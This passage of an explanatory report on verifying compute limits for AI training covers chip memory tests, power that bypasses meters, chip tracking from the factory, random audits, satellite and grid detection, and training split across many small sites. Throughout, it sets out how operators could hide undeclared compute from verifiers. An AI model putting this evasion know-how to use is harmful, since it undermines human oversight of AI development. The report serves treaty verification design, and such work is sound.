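If the operator has moved the block to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. Monfared and colleagues tested this with a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. In 550 measurements, the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds, so the researchers could easily tell them apart, and they could also do so remotely. When a model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the block into main memory, the answers slowed visibly.

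The three puzzles have to run continuously, which uses extra power and memory and slows legitimate work. They would also add to the energy that the verifier is trying to explain. The memory test hardly affects power or speed because it runs only at random intervals, of up to two minutes in the experiments. However, it occupies three quarters of the chip's memory the whole time, so it suits chips that are supposed to be idle better than chips that run a large declared model.

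A chip that passes the memory test could still be running a model that fits in the remaining 20 gigabytes. If a chip answers slowly, the verifier knows only that something else was using it, not what that was. Monfared and colleagues did not set formal pass or fail thresholds, or measure how often honest operators would fail the tests or dishonest ones would pass.

The tests also do not identify an individual chip. The researchers suggest using small rounding differences to recognise the chip's model, but another chip of the same model would give the same result. A correct answer therefore shows only that some chip of the declared type was free. A verifier could reduce this problem by testing all the declared chips at once, because the operator would then need that many free chips to answer.

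Timing is also a poor way to find out whether a chip is faster than declared. A timed test establishes only a minimum speed, because a chip can always run slower than its hardware allows.

### Power the meter doesn't record

If a fifth of the example cluster's 130 megawatts bypassed the meter, the verifier would see 104 megawatts. It would then estimate 80,000 chips instead of 100,000 and 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 3.1 × 10²⁶.

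A much smaller gap can matter if all of the unrecorded power goes to undeclared work. One megawatt runs about 770 H100s with their servers, which perform 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. In the same period, 4.2 megawatts, or about 3% of the site's power, would reach the European threshold. The hidden-compute bound doesn't cover this case because it applies only to energy that the meter records.

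The verifier can look for such a gap by comparing meter readings at different points. The reading at the grid connection, minus cooling and electrical losses, should equal the sum of the readings at the racks. This works for large differences, but a 3% difference is smaller than the 5% error of some sensors and the 4% that Meta's power supplies lose in conversion. The comparison also fails if the power comes from an on-site generator and passes neither meter.

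A site's cooling equipment can be used to estimate its power use without relying on the wiring. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that such estimates are often off by tens of percent. If so, they can reveal a site that draws twice its metered power, but not one that draws 3% more.

Counting the chips is probably the best protection against a small amount of power bypassing the meters. Unmetered electricity adds no capacity without chips to use it, and however much power the chips receive, their total computing speed can't exceed their number multiplied by the peak speed of each. If inspectors have counted every chip and put a meter on each server, they still need to check only that the meters are accurate and that nobody has tampered with them.

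### Work that ran at another site

Compute accounting can give the wrong result if declared work ran elsewhere. Suppose the operator declares a job that would occupy the example cluster for 45 of the 90 days, but runs it somewhere else. The verifier would consider those 45 days explained, even though the chips were free to perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ undeclared operations.

Re-execution would not reveal undeclared chips, because it checks whether a result is correct, not which chips produced it. The power reading might also look normal if the undeclared work used about as much energy as the declared job.

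Knowing where the chips are helps a little. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could confirm their own location by replying to servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and the method fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it in another device. Even with a genuine reply, the verifier wouldn't know what work the chip had done.

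The more general solution is to account for all of an operator's sites together. Work that moves from site A to site B takes up chip time at B, so if the verifier knows about both sites, the total will show a discrepancy. Moving work helps hide computation only if site B or some of its chips are undeclared.

Adding up sites matters even when every declaration is true. A site with 20,000 H100s would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is below the Californian threshold. If five such sites trained one model together, the total would be three times the threshold.

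### Following chips from the factory

A verifier can look for undeclared sites by searching for the buildings or by tracking the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and many small sites may be able to train a model together. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, which makes production easier to monitor. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

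Inspectors can check a factory's production figures against its equipment. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the floor area and the number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, would give an upper limit on the number of chips a factory could have made. The verifier can then calculate:

Unaccounted chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips at declared sites

*How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips can currently be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. According to the paper, further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

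It treats that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is too high to help much in enforcing current thresholds, since a million H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the European threshold in seven hours. A 1% error in the production figure would also change the remainder by about 200,000 chips, twice the number in the example cluster. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be.

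Better records would start at the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that makers register every high-performance chip at production, with routine audits and surprise inspections. It acknowledges that this is difficult because factories make millions of chips a year and the chips are easy to carry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar system in which the last registered holder is responsible if a chip disappears, so each company has a reason to watch its customers.

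According to that proposal, random audits would probably be enough, since anyone who wants to train a frontier model needs a lot of chips. The sampling formula supports this. If 10,000 of 20.2 million registered chips had gone to an undeclared site, auditors would need to check about 6,000 random chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 1,000 had been diverted, they would need to check about 60,000. One missing chip would not prove a violation, because companies also lose and scrap equipment.

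Auditors may not have to travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could choose serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send in those chips at short notice. Staff would check each chip against the export records and return it. The method would require secure storage and trained staff at American diplomatic and commercial offices, but according to the paper, it should add only slightly to the number of chips that owners already send back and forth.

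These checks all work better for new chips than for old ones. Baker and colleagues describe existing chips as a challenge, though they expect that a verifier could still establish the location and owner of many of them. Customs data might help, for example by showing that a region has imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres need.

### How small a site can satellites find?

Satellite images can reveal sites that chip records miss. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that such images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. This figure comes from one test of a classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 megawatts). Four examples are too few to establish an exact limit, and the paper notes that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller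 sites.

Larger undeclared sites are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a cooling tower on such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

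The table adds the time each site would need to reach the European threshold at 40% utilisation. The power figures use the paper's round value of 1 kilowatt per H100.

| H100s | Power | Data centres of at least this size worldwide | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 8 years |

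The counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which does not include a count for 1 megawatt. They think the first range is probably too low because their data lacked many company-owned and Chinese sites. Even so, there are at least seven times as many data centres above 0.1 megawatts as above 10, and a verifier would have to find them among a much larger number of other buildings.

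Whether a 10-megawatt limit is good enough depends on the rule being enforced. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach the lowest threshold in three days but would need eight years to reach the highest. One proposal would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. With their servers, 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, which is less than a typical fast charger for electric cars and too little for any satellite to detect.

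The detection limit also becomes less useful as chips improve. At the rates of efficiency growth given earlier, a 10-megawatt site built three years later could do two to four times as much computing and would reach the European threshold in one to two weeks.

Infrared images could reveal concealed data centres that ordinary images miss. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because heat is difficult to mask, though they don't say how large a site must be to be detected. Sensors near a suspicious building could also pick up the vibration or noise of cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* treats such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since somebody first has to know where to put them.

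### Grid data and private generators

Electricity records can also help find undeclared data centres, because a data centre's demand stays high and fairly flat at night, when most commercial buildings use less power. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that a constant load of 10 megawatts is visible to the utility, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. At 1 megawatt, the candidates also include large hospitals, hotels and refrigerated warehouses. At 0.1 megawatts, a data centre looks like an ordinary mid-sized business, of which the United States has millions.

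Grid records are most useful when combined with images. A building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much electricity as a factory deserves a closer look, even if neither fact would be suspicious alone. But the verifier needs the utility's cooperation, and may not get it in a country that is breaking an agreement.

A site with its own generators may not appear in grid records. If it doesn't, a grid-based estimate of its capacity would be zero, however large the site was. Private generation is not suspicious in itself, and according to the paper, policies that encourage data centres to bring their own power may make it common.

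However, generators leave other traces. A gas generator that turns 40% of the energy in its fuel into electricity gives off 15 megawatts of heat for every 10 megawatts of electricity it supplies. The chips turn that electricity into heat too, which brings the total to 25 megawatts, so such a site should be easier to find in infrared images than one on the grid. It also needs a steady supply of fuel.

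Deliberate concealment makes all these limits less certain. *How to Catch a GPU* describes hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult but does not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underwater data centres a comparatively unlikely means of concealment, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs and the construction would be visible. They also say that the heat from a working site would be hard to detect.

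### Training spread over many small sites

An operator might not need a large site. If the example cluster's 100,000 chips were split among 100 buildings, each building would draw about 1.3 megawatts, well below the size that satellites reliably detect. Together, the chips could reach the European threshold in about three days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster.

In practice the sites would be slower, because training requires them to exchange large amounts of data. At 16 bits each, the adjustments to a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, while a page of text sent to a user takes up a few thousand bytes. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference at declared sites. An agreement could require the chips to be in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The groups could still answer users'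 questions but could not efficiently train a model with other groups or sites.

Such limits have no effect at undeclared sites, and researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart think that sites with around 5,000 chips could work together on a large training run, so a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Chip records are less sensitive to this problem, because 100,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the records whether they are in one building or 100. The records would fail if training moved to ordinary consumer devices, which no register of AI chips would cover. Baker and colleagues expect that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could still be effective in that case, since a very widely spread network would probably involve many accomplices. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama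 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, mostly excluding the people who built and maintained the data centres. Those numbers could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering, which would reduce the chance that someone reveals the training.
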